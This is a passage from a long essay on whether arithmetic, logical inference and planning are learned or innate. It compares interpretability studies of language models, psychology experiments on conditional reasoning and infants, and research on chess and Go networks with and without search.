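The line can help to rule out 195. The circle that repeats after 100 has a different point for each number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would give a wrong answer. On the circle that repeats after 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an AI research company's account of its later work on Llama, suggests that this is why the models need the small circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar guess, comparing the circles to decimal digits and the line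 to a slide rule, which gives only approximate answers. People seem to have something like both, since they start with a rough sense of quantity and later learn digits.

The network stores angles as sines and cosines, so it can't just add them. It might use the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For the third row of the table, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this. They couldn't isolate the calculation, but they traced the steps around it in GPT-J. Components called attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

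A shape inside a network could be a by-product that the network never uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a causal test. They gave GPT-J a sum and saved its internal activity for the first number. Then they gave it a sum with a different first number, replaced the activity for that number with the saved activity, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the saved activity, by 7.21 with just the fitted helix, and by only 3.09 with a fitted polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order didn't work. The helix captured less of what GPT-J uses for some other problems, such as multiplying by 1.5, so this is good evidence about addition but not about all arithmetic.

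### Addition by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised sums. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more likely, and the model outputs 158 because many of them raise its likelihood.

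Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the most important neurons into rules like these. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it should help with fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. In Pythia, the rules also appeared early in training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined, which suggests that the rules hadn't replaced an earlier algorithm. The problems Llama got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly.

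The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 looks like a narrow rule when studied alone, but it could also mark one point on the circle on which numbers repeat every 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as one part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods the models use. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in these models an open problem.

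Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since connected individual neurons to the circles. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons in groups that each compute the sum for one circle. Llama also uses these neurons for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months.

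To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, and Llama tended to answer 14. Copying activity from 6 + 8 into the month question made it answer February. When Llama got a month wrong, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Goodfire calls the causal story "compelling, but incomplete", because moving positions on the circles changed Llama's answers only when the signals were many times stronger than normal.

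### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own language models, adds 36 and 59. They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimates the answer at about 92, and the other uses a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Combining the two results gives 95. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found a similar split, in which some parts of a model approximate the size of the answer while others compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

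When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed none of these steps. Claude had learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it had learned to do sums separately from that. People's accounts of their own thinking could be wrong in the same way. Someone who writes down the carried 1 is clearly using the school method, but someone who answers at once and then explains how may be describing the method she was taught rather than what she just did.

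Claude also uses this method when a task requires addition but isn't written as a sum. The table entry for 6 and 9 became active when Claude predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it filled in the year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Similarly, *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes addition circuits that a network also came to use for subtraction when it learned both.

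Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, still got 2% of the sums wrong. But rotation is an exact method if the angles are accurate. So is column addition, which people learn at school and can use on numbers of any length. A general learner can therefore acquire an exact, well-organised procedure. Even if people plan in orderly, distinct steps that they can use on many kinds of problem, that wouldn't be enough to show that the steps were built in.

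## Propositional logic: rules, mental models or learned habits

The 2020 commenter grouped propositional logic with arithmetic as things people clearly do the dumb way. That claim is easier to defend for textbook logic in general than for its simplest inferences. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the statements are about. Psychologists have mostly studied arguments with "if", using four inferences from a rule such as "if he has measles, he has a fever".

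| Inference | Extra information | Conclusion | Valid? | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | He has measles | He has a fever | Yes | 100% |
| Modus tollens | He has no fever | He doesn't have measles | Yes | 60% |
| Affirming the consequent | He has a fever | He has measles | No | 75% |
| Denying the antecedent | He doesn't have measles | He has no fever | No | 55% |

The last two are fallacies because flu can cause a fever too. The acceptance rates are rough figures that *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* quotes from earlier research on abstract rules about letters and numbers. The rates vary between groups. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* compares two groups that accepted affirming the consequent in 63% and 82% of their answers, though nearly everyone in both accepted modus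 ponens.

Some of these fallacies may come from a reasonable reading of the word "if". A child who hears "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" rightly concludes that without homework there will be no television. She has understood the rule as "if and only if", which makes all four inferences valid. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) combined 39 experiments with 2,378 people and found that 42% drew all four inferences, while 18% drew just the two that textbook logic allows. The analysis left out anyone who rejected modus ponens, on the grounds that they had failed to reason at all, so it can't show how common it is to reject modus ponens.

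### Wason's four cards

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder test. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The correct choices are A, which would break the rule if it had an odd number on its back, and 7, which would break it if it had a vowel. The 4 can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't forbid a consonant with an even number. Of the first 128 students tested, 46% chose A and 4, 33% chose only A, and five got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.

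Wason thought that people were looking for evidence to confirm the rule. Later experiments suggested that they simply pick the cards the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a negated rule: if there is an odd number on one side, the other side does *not* have an uppercase letter. People still tend to choose the odd number and the uppercase letter, seeming to ignore the "not". This time their choice is correct, because those two cards could break the rule.

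People do much better with some familiar rules. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined the results of 228 experiments. The correct choice made up 19% of answers for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport, and 64% for rules about what people are allowed to do, such as "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". These figures count only the four most common kinds of answer, so they overstate how many people succeeded.

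Leda Cosmides, an evolutionary psychologist, proposed that people have a built-in module for detecting cheats, meaning anyone who takes a benefit without meeting its condition. Our ancestors would have gained a lot by noticing them. *Reason and less* cites as evidence a jump from about 6% correct to about 80% when an arbitrary rule becomes a social contract. If Cosmides is right, people evolved some ability to reason about rules, but not a general logic, because the module would not help with a rule about vowels and even numbers.

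The jump has other possible explanations. In the abstract version people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the beer version they take the rule as given and look for someone who may be breaking it. The second task may be easier to understand. Abe and colleagues also describe a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. People do well with this rule too, although a nurse without gloves puts herself at risk and doesn't cheat anyone. A defender of modules could add another one for precautions, but a general grasp of "must" and "may", which a child could learn from years of being told what to do, would explain both cases. Familiarity also matters for some of these rules. Ragni and colleagues mention that a rule about postage on letters helped only people who knew such a rule, though other rules of this kind helped people who had never seen them before.

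### The same effects in language models

Language models, like people, do better on card problems with rules about what people must do than on ones with arbitrary rules, even though the models didn't evolve to catch cheats. Abe and colleagues gave nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 80 problems of each kind, and every model got more of the "must" problems right. Qwen3-32B, for example, got 98.8% of them right without any worked examples, compared with 60.0% of the arbitrary ones. The human pattern alone is therefore poor evidence for an inborn module for catching cheats. The models' results don't rule one out, though, because the models learned from text by people who might have one.

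People also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers, but it may sound fine because roses are flowers. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested people and language models on three kinds of problem, including Wason's cards, and reported that both were more accurate when the content supported the correct answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) says that researchers have since found the effect in language models for many other rules of propositional logic. Language models also have trouble with the same argument forms as people. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*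 (2025), most of the models tested had the most trouble with modus tollens among the valid arguments and with affirming the consequent among the fallacies.

Some newer models have almost lost the bias towards believable conclusions. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on arguments where logic agrees with intuition and arguments where the two conflict:

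| Model | Logic and intuition agree | Logic and intuition conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Training evidently makes a large difference. Depending on its training, a general learner can reason much as people do, mistakes included, or almost ignore content. The human mistakes therefore fit the view that people learn logic, but they would also fit a built-in procedure that people often fail to apply.

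### Three accounts of how people reason from "if"

The psychologists Martin Braine and Lance Rips each proposed that the mind contains formal rules of inference. Modus ponens is one of these rules, so people apply it at once. Rips's account has no rule for modus tollens, so people have to construct that inference in steps. Suppose you know that measles causes a fever and that a boy has no fever. If you assume he has measles, it follows by modus ponens that he has a fever. That contradicts what you know, so you conclude that he doesn't have measles. This account predicts that inferences get harder as they need more steps, and that the subject matter shouldn't affect which rules apply. Its defenders usually think the basic rules are built in.

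Philip Johnson-Laird thinks that people imagine possibilities instead. The measles rule allows three: measles with a fever, no measles and no fever, and no measles with a fever. To save effort, people begin with only the first and a vague note that there are others. Modus ponens follows directly from that one possibility. For modus tollens, they have to work out the other two and see which possibilities remain when there is no fever. The account also predicts that modus tollens should be easier with "if and only if", because there are then only two possibilities. Ragni and colleagues argue that rule theories don't predict this.

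Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater doubt that people are doing logic in either sense. They think people hear "if p then q" as "q is likely when p is true", and accept a conclusion to the extent that the new information makes it probable. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients. Seventy have measles, and 63 of those have a fever. Of the other 30, 15 have a fever. The four inferences then come out as follows:

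- Modus ponens: 63 of the 70 with measles have a fever, or 90%.
- Affirming the consequent: 63 of the 78 with a fever have measles, or 81%.
- Modus tollens: 15 of the 22 without a fever don't have measles, or 68%.
- Denying the antecedent: 15 of the 30 without measles have no fever, or 50%.

This order matches people's acceptance rates, although only two of the inferences are logically valid. But the order depends on the probabilities. If measles were rare at the clinic, the conclusion of modus tollens would be more probable than that of affirming the consequent. The account therefore needs an independent measure of the probabilities people have in mind.

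The probabilistic account does explain some odd details. Oaksford, Chater and Larkin combined earlier experiments in which 70% of people denied the antecedent when this led to a negative conclusion, but only 46% did when it led to a positive one. The two inferences have the same logical form. For someone weighing probabilities, though, "the number isn't 7" is a safer guess than "the number is 7", because most numbers aren't 7. The account can also explain why people choose the 4 in Wason's task. Someone who wants to know whether a rare drug causes a rare rash would learn more by asking people with the rash what they took than by asking the many people without it.

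Exceptions are a problem for the simplest rule theory. Someone who hears "if you turn the key, the car starts" and then "she turned the key" may wonder whether the battery is flat. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning* describes research in which adults accepted modus ponens less readily when they thought of such exceptions. A rule theorist can reply that people add an unstated premise about the battery and then apply the rule correctly. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

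Attempts to decide between the theories haven't settled much. In the 39 experiments, versions of Johnson-Laird's theory fitted best when people stated their own conclusions or judged one they were given. When people chose from a list, a theory in which they suppose that the "if" part is true and reason by either intuition or analysis did better. Johnson-Laird helped run this comparison, which left out two of the main rivals. The rule theories were missing because nobody had put them into the necessary mathematical form. Ragni and colleagues excluded the probabilistic theory because it in effect treats a person's four answers as independent, and they found that the answers depend on each other.

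There are at least 15 theories of Wason's task. Ragni and colleagues favour one that Johnson-Laird and Wason proposed in 1970. In this theory, people without insight choose the cards that the rule mentions, and people with complete insight choose the cards that could show it to be false. Critics quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) replied that the data can't determine the quantities in this model, and that the model often fits the results badly.

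As with planning, a theory that fits adults' answers well wouldn't show where the procedure came from. Adults might have been born with a rule for modus ponens, or they might have learned it from thousands of sentences containing "if". Evidence about origins has to come from people who have had less time to learn.

### Elimination in infants

Infants may reason by elimination before they can say much. Adults do this when they know that something is in one of two places, find that it isn't in the first, and conclude that it is in the second. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, showed short films to infants aged 12 and 19 months. In one, an umbrella and a doll with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them, but only the top sticks out, so the infant can't tell which it is. Then the screen drops and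 reveals the umbrella, so the doll must be in the cup.

Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. The 19-month-olds looked for an average of 10.5 seconds when the cup turned out to hold an umbrella and 7.7 seconds when it held the doll. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. Because the infants might have been reacting only to seeing an umbrella twice in a row, Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues made another version in which the expected ending showed the same object twice. Both age groups again looked longer at the ending that contradicted the inference.

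The infants' pupils also gave some indication of when they worked it out, widening more when they could first identify the hidden object than in a film where they had already seen which object went into the cup. Adults showed the same pattern, only faster. In *Logic in babies* (2018), a commentary in *Science*, the psychologist Justin Halberda accepted that the infants had used process of elimination.

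However, an infant could do this without concepts like "or" and "not". She might keep one mental record for the object in the cup and another for the object behind the screen. Once she sees that the umbrella belongs to the second record, only the doll is left for the first. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues allow that the ability may depend on this kind of object tracking. They still prefer logical inference as the simpler explanation, and point out that a reasoner who tried one possibility after another would also have to represent the alternatives. The experiment is good evidence that elimination doesn't require much language. But a one-year-old has spent months watching things disappear and come back, so it is weaker evidence that elimination doesn't have to be learned.

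Older children do surprisingly badly when they have to act on such an inference. In a task by Shanti Mody and Susan Carey, an experimenter hides one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then shows the child that one cup is empty. The best choice is the other cup in that pair, which must have a sticker, whereas each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. Children manage this from about age three, but two-and-a-half-year-olds don't. In an easier task with only two cups, toddlers could succeed just by avoiding the empty one.

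Even the later success could have a simple explanation. A child might guess one place for each sticker and change her guess only when a cup turns out to be empty. She would then be equally sure of one cup in each pair and would choose the right one about half the time, compared with a third if she chose at random among the closed cups. Only a success rate clearly above half would suggest that she knows the difference between "must be" and "might be". But young children may fail because they can't yet hold several cups in mind or stop themselves from reaching, so their late success doesn't show that they learned elimination late.

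### A language of thought, and where the brain does logic

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that some logic must exist before learning can begin. If learning means testing hypotheses, he argued, a learner must already be able to formulate them, which requires something like "not" and "or". His larger proposal was a language of thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as the idea that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner formal language, which is different from any spoken one and which its defenders often take to be innate. Jean Piaget, by contrast, thought that logic results from a long development that continues into adolescence.

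In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the language of thought with newer evidence. They argued that perception, quick intuitive judgement, and the thinking of infants and animals all show a cluster of language-like features, such as separate parts that can combine in new ways and operators like "not". Their argument is about the format of thought, which could be present at birth without any particular rule for using it. Fodor's argument about learning is weaker than it once looked, because gradient descent changes a network's weights without an explicit hypothesis, and networks trained this way can end up reasoning from "if" statements.

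People probably don't do logical reasoning in English. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 23 adults while they judged arguments. The adults found modus tollens harder than modus ponens, but their language areas responded about equally to both. Other frontal and parietal areas responded more to modus tollens, and these were also separate from the network that responds to demanding tasks in general. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a 2025 preprint, likewise describes a group of frontal areas that support formal reasoning and are distinct from both the language network and the general network for demanding tasks.

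Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. One worked out 19 of 25 hidden rules for changing lists of numbers, and the other worked out 39 of 40. Both scored well above average for their age on a test with patterns of shapes. The men couldn't have read arguments in words, so these tests involve guessing a rule as well as deducing things from it. Both men had used language for decades before their injuries, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether people need language to learn to reason.

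A separate brain network for logic could come from learning rather than evolution. Learning produces the brain's specialised reading region, and trained language models develop specialised machinery through learning alone. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model's internal activity that would keep its reasoning from "if" intact. At a middle layer of Gemma 4 12B, where the activity is a list of 3,840 numbers, a single weighted combination of those numbers was enough, while in Qwen3-8B it took two combinations.

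Removing just that part reduced the models' accuracy on the logic problems to about chance, but they could still largely answer factual questions and multiply. Keeping only that part had the opposite effect. The part also worked with made-up words, so it wasn't tied to particular content. It may not be a full logic mechanism, since one number could represent "valid" or "invalid" after earlier layers had worked out the answer. Even so, nobody designed either model to have a separate place for logic.

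The commenter's verdict that logic is "clearly learned" is well supported for logic as a formal skill. People have trouble with Wason's card task, they accept fallacies, and the Uzbek peasants Luria interviewed declined to reason from premises alone. Setting aside what one knows to do so seems to be a learned habit. The verdict is too strong for modus ponens and elimination, because one-year-olds may already reason by elimination and nobody has traced how children acquire either inference. These are also the inferences that planning needs most. For example, a traveler who finds one of two roads closed only has to conclude that she should take the other.

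## How well networks plan with and without hand-coded search

Choosing between two roads when one is closed takes a single inference, but a chess player may have to consider several moves, several replies to each, and what she could do after every reply. AlphaZero does this with a search algorithm that engineers wrote. Other networks choose their moves without searching, and how much worse they play gives some idea of whether a brain would need a built-in search. But a network that doesn't search while it plays may have learned from a program that does, which makes the comparison easy to misread.

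### A chess network that plays without searching

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to play chess without hand-coded search. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a conventional chess program, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, taking 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which the transformer learned to predict from the position and the move.

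The network estimates a value for every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each choice takes about 30 forward passes. The program has no hand-coded search through the opponent's replies, though the network may have learned to work through them internally.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. In fast games on Lichess it earned a rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

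### What the ratings can and can't show

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If one player is d points ahead, her expected share of the points is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 400-point rating lead is therefore expected to score about 91% of the available game points. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that adding the same number to every rating wouldn't change any of the predictions. A rating is meaningful only relative to the other players in the same pool, so the network's two Lichess ratings don't show that it played worse against programs.

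Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. People often resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and may benefit from a later mistake. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the ratings of people and programs may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks like this one. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, and online ratings are well above face-to-face ratings for players of equal strength. Chess engines are rated on a third scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating of 3652 for Stockfish from an engine list, far above any rating in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran.

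In that tournament, each pair of programs played 400 games. Ruoss and colleagues set their own network's rating at 2299, its Lichess rating against programs, and calculated the other ratings relative to it. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

| Program | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
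| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |

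The clearest comparisons are between versions of the same program with and without search. A search of 400 simulations adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. By the formula above, the full programs should score about 96% and 98% against their own policy networks. Stockfish should score about 91% against the transformer trained on its evaluations. Comparing that transformer with Leela or AlphaZero is less informative, because those programs were trained differently and take the game's earlier moves as input.

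The value networks fall in between. A program uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move, and the network estimates how good that position is. This very small search recovers 126 of Leela's 566 points and 215 of AlphaZero's 693. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also reports that looking one move ahead with a value network beats choosing a move directly with a policy network.

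### The search moved into training

The transformer doesn't search when it plays, but Stockfish used search to produce every value the transformer was trained on. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion values would take a single processor about 24 years to compute. This is amortized planning, in which the search is done in advance. Ruoss and colleagues don't expect a network trained this way to become much better than the engine that produced its training values.

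The games on Lichess also involved a little search by Stockfish. In easily won positions, the network gave several moves nearly the same value and sometimes switched between different ways of winning without completing any of them. It kept no record of which win its earlier moves had been leading to. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave each of them a chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish agreed. A person who plans a route usually remembers it and sticks to it, but judging each next step well doesn't guarantee that consistency.

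The network also depends on familiar kinds of position, since stored answers are least reliable when something has changed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that it drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. The pieces still move the same way, so a hand-coded search would still correctly work out what each move leads to, although its estimates of who was winning might get worse.

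### Newer networks and longer puzzles

Searchless chess networks have since become stronger and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) treat each of the 64 squares as a separate input and let the network adjust which squares it connects according to the position. Their policy network has 191 million weights and learned from games that Leela played with searches of 600 positions per move. In a tournament rated on the same scale, it reached 2374 with a single forward pass per move. Each pass took about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, while the 2024 network needed 427 billion to choose a move. Using the new network to evaluate the position after every legal move raised its rating to 2466.

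Much of this gain in efficiency came from a layout that suits chess. It made it easier for the network to learn how squares relate to each other, but the engineers didn't code a planning method into the network.

The tournament included no program that searched, so it didn't directly measure how far the new network is from full search. The indirect evidence is that the new network was 278 points stronger than an older Leela network without search, but only a little over 100 points stronger when Monroe and colleagues put both into the full Leela program, which searches. This fits gwern's view that a better network needs search less. But very strong programs draw many of their games, which also makes the differences between them look smaller.

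A single pass has particular trouble with long sequences. Miłosz and colleagues tested the network on positions where one side can force checkmate within a given number of moves. It had to find a winning move at every step.

| Forced checkmate in | Whole sequence correct | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | about 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | about 94% |
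| 4 moves | 77.2% | about 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | about 75% |

The network completes fewer of the longer sequences partly because they offer more chances to go wrong, and partly because the first move gets harder to find as the checkmate gets further away. After a correct first move, a checkmate in five becomes a checkmate in four, which the network completes about 77% of the time. To complete 58% of the checkmates in five, it must get the first move right about 75% of the time. These estimates are rough, because each row uses different positions. A harder first move is what one would expect if the network can consider only a limited amount before answering.

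In 71% of the failures, the correct move was the network's second choice, so a brief search comparing its top two moves might well have found the mistake. This supports gwern's description of search as a way to catch the occasional blind spot, at least for a network that is already very good.

Miłosz and colleagues also tried to improve the network by having it play itself without any search. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained only 17 ± 8 rating points, and puzzle accuracy had risen by about one percentage point. Training another version on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 258 points. A high puzzle score is therefore weak evidence of good planning over a whole game. Similarly, the 2024 transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower.

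### Search matters more in some tasks

The difference in Go has been much larger. In 2017 DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing itself. Its network alone, with no search, was rated 3,055. A player 2,130 points behind would almost never win. The network had learned from search throughout its training, so poor training examples can't explain the gap.

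Search improved MuZero's play less in Atari video games than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero gained as much from extra search time using its learned model as AlphaZero did using the real rules. This held for searches of up to 10 seconds, although searches during training had taken about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search improved the score only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even when it followed its policy network alone.

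Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari games, so searching through it helps less. They also think the policy network had already learned much of what search could add. Similarly, an animal that mostly repeats familiar actions might show little sign of needing to plan, even if planning had been important while it was learning.

### How much training replaces a search

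gwern bet that ten to a thousand times more computing power could replace MuZero's search. Jones measured a trade of this kind in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Then he varied how much they searched when they played, from a single position to 512.

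On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training computation could make up for about a fifteenfold cut in computation during play, until the search covered only one position. MuZero uses 800 simulations per move in board games. Since 800 is about 15^2.47, replacing them at Jones's rate would take 10^2.47, or roughly 300, times as much training computation. That falls within the range of gwern's bet.

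Jones's rate might not hold for chess or Go. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and Jones could train a network to roughly the same standard in under three hours on one graphics card. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) says that researchers have found similar returns to extra training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results don't show how much search the training could replace in those games.

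The extra training is also mostly search. Jones's networks learned from games in which they searched 64 positions before each move, and Monroe and colleagues note that generating such games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method. So the exchange rate describes the trade-off between searching during training and searching during play. It doesn't show that a network could have become equally good without any search.

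Jones was surprised at first that training could replace search with so little computation, since a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position the network might encounter. This makes training worthwhile for choices that come up often. Someone who travels to work every day can learn a good route once and stop thinking about it. For a trip she will make only once, it may take less effort to work out the route when she needs it.

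### Planning as a way to learn

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines how search helps MuZero. During training, search selects MuZero's actions, which affects the situations it encounters, and produces the improved choices that the network is trained to copy. After training, search can also help MuZero select actions.

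Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks, which included Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They set the score of an untrained network at 0% and that of the full MuZero at 100%. The following versions didn't search at all once training was over:

| Use of search in training | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead to produce learning targets | 46.7% |
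| Searches deeply to produce learning targets | 68.5% |
| Searches deeply to choose actions, and looks one step ahead for targets | 66.7% |

Each use of deeper search in training added about 20 points, even though the finished network played without it. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning is most useful during learning.

This complicates the question about brains, because an adult who decides at a glance might have learned to do so using a planning procedure that she now rarely uses. But a learner could begin with something much simpler than a deep tree search, since the version that looked only one step ahead got almost halfway to full MuZero's performance. Planning just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go, and simple, shallow methods did as well as complex ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks.

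Planning also improved flexibility less than people often assume. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained systems on new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. With a good enough model, planning could make up for small differences from the training mazes, but it didn't by itself produce strong performance in unfamiliar ones. A search procedure can't predict the effects of a road closure if the world model is wrong about the other roads. If people adapt well to new situations, their world models may matter as much as how they search.

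### Giving a network the tree

Byrnes's estimate was for a network without a built-in tree search, whereas MCTSnets have the basic structure of one built in. In *Learning to search with MCTSnets*, an MCTSnet solved 84% of Sokoban levels with 25 simulations per move. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number, and needed about 20 times as many simulations to match the MCTSnet. A stronger version of the ordinary search, which also used a learned policy, solved about 65%.

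The researchers also gave MCTSnet a fake simulator that always returned the current position. This version had as many weights and could do as much computation, but it performed worse. MCTSnet's success therefore came partly from information in the futures it simulated, not just from the size of the network.

Besides the tree structure, the researchers still gave the network a perfect simulator, and they trained it to copy moves that ordinary tree search had chosen with about 2,000 simulations each. *Learning to search with MCTSnets* notes that searches of this size resemble human plans more than the enormous searches of game-playing programs do.

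TreeQN, the network that gwern cited, learns its own model of what actions lead to, so it doesn't need a supplied simulator. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017) reports that TreeQN did better than similar networks without a tree on a box-pushing task and several Atari games.

### Search written out as text

Language models can search without a hand-coded search tree by writing down a possible step, checking it, and going back if it fails. Models trained to work through problems at length in this way are called reasoning models.

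The Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025 how its model R1 came to reason this way. In one experiment, the company rewarded a language model for correct final answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, without first showing it worked examples. The model began to write longer answers, recheck its steps and try other approaches, though nobody had coded these habits as a search procedure. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who reason like this, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would have produced these habits.

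DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, but a piece of reasoning can continue in vastly more ways. When the researchers limited how far each branch could spread, the model tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than similar ones. They also had trouble training a network to judge unfinished reasoning, and tree search uses those judgements to decide where to look next. They thought tree search could still help a finished model answer questions, but they couldn't use it to improve the model repeatedly, as had been done with AlphaGo's successors.

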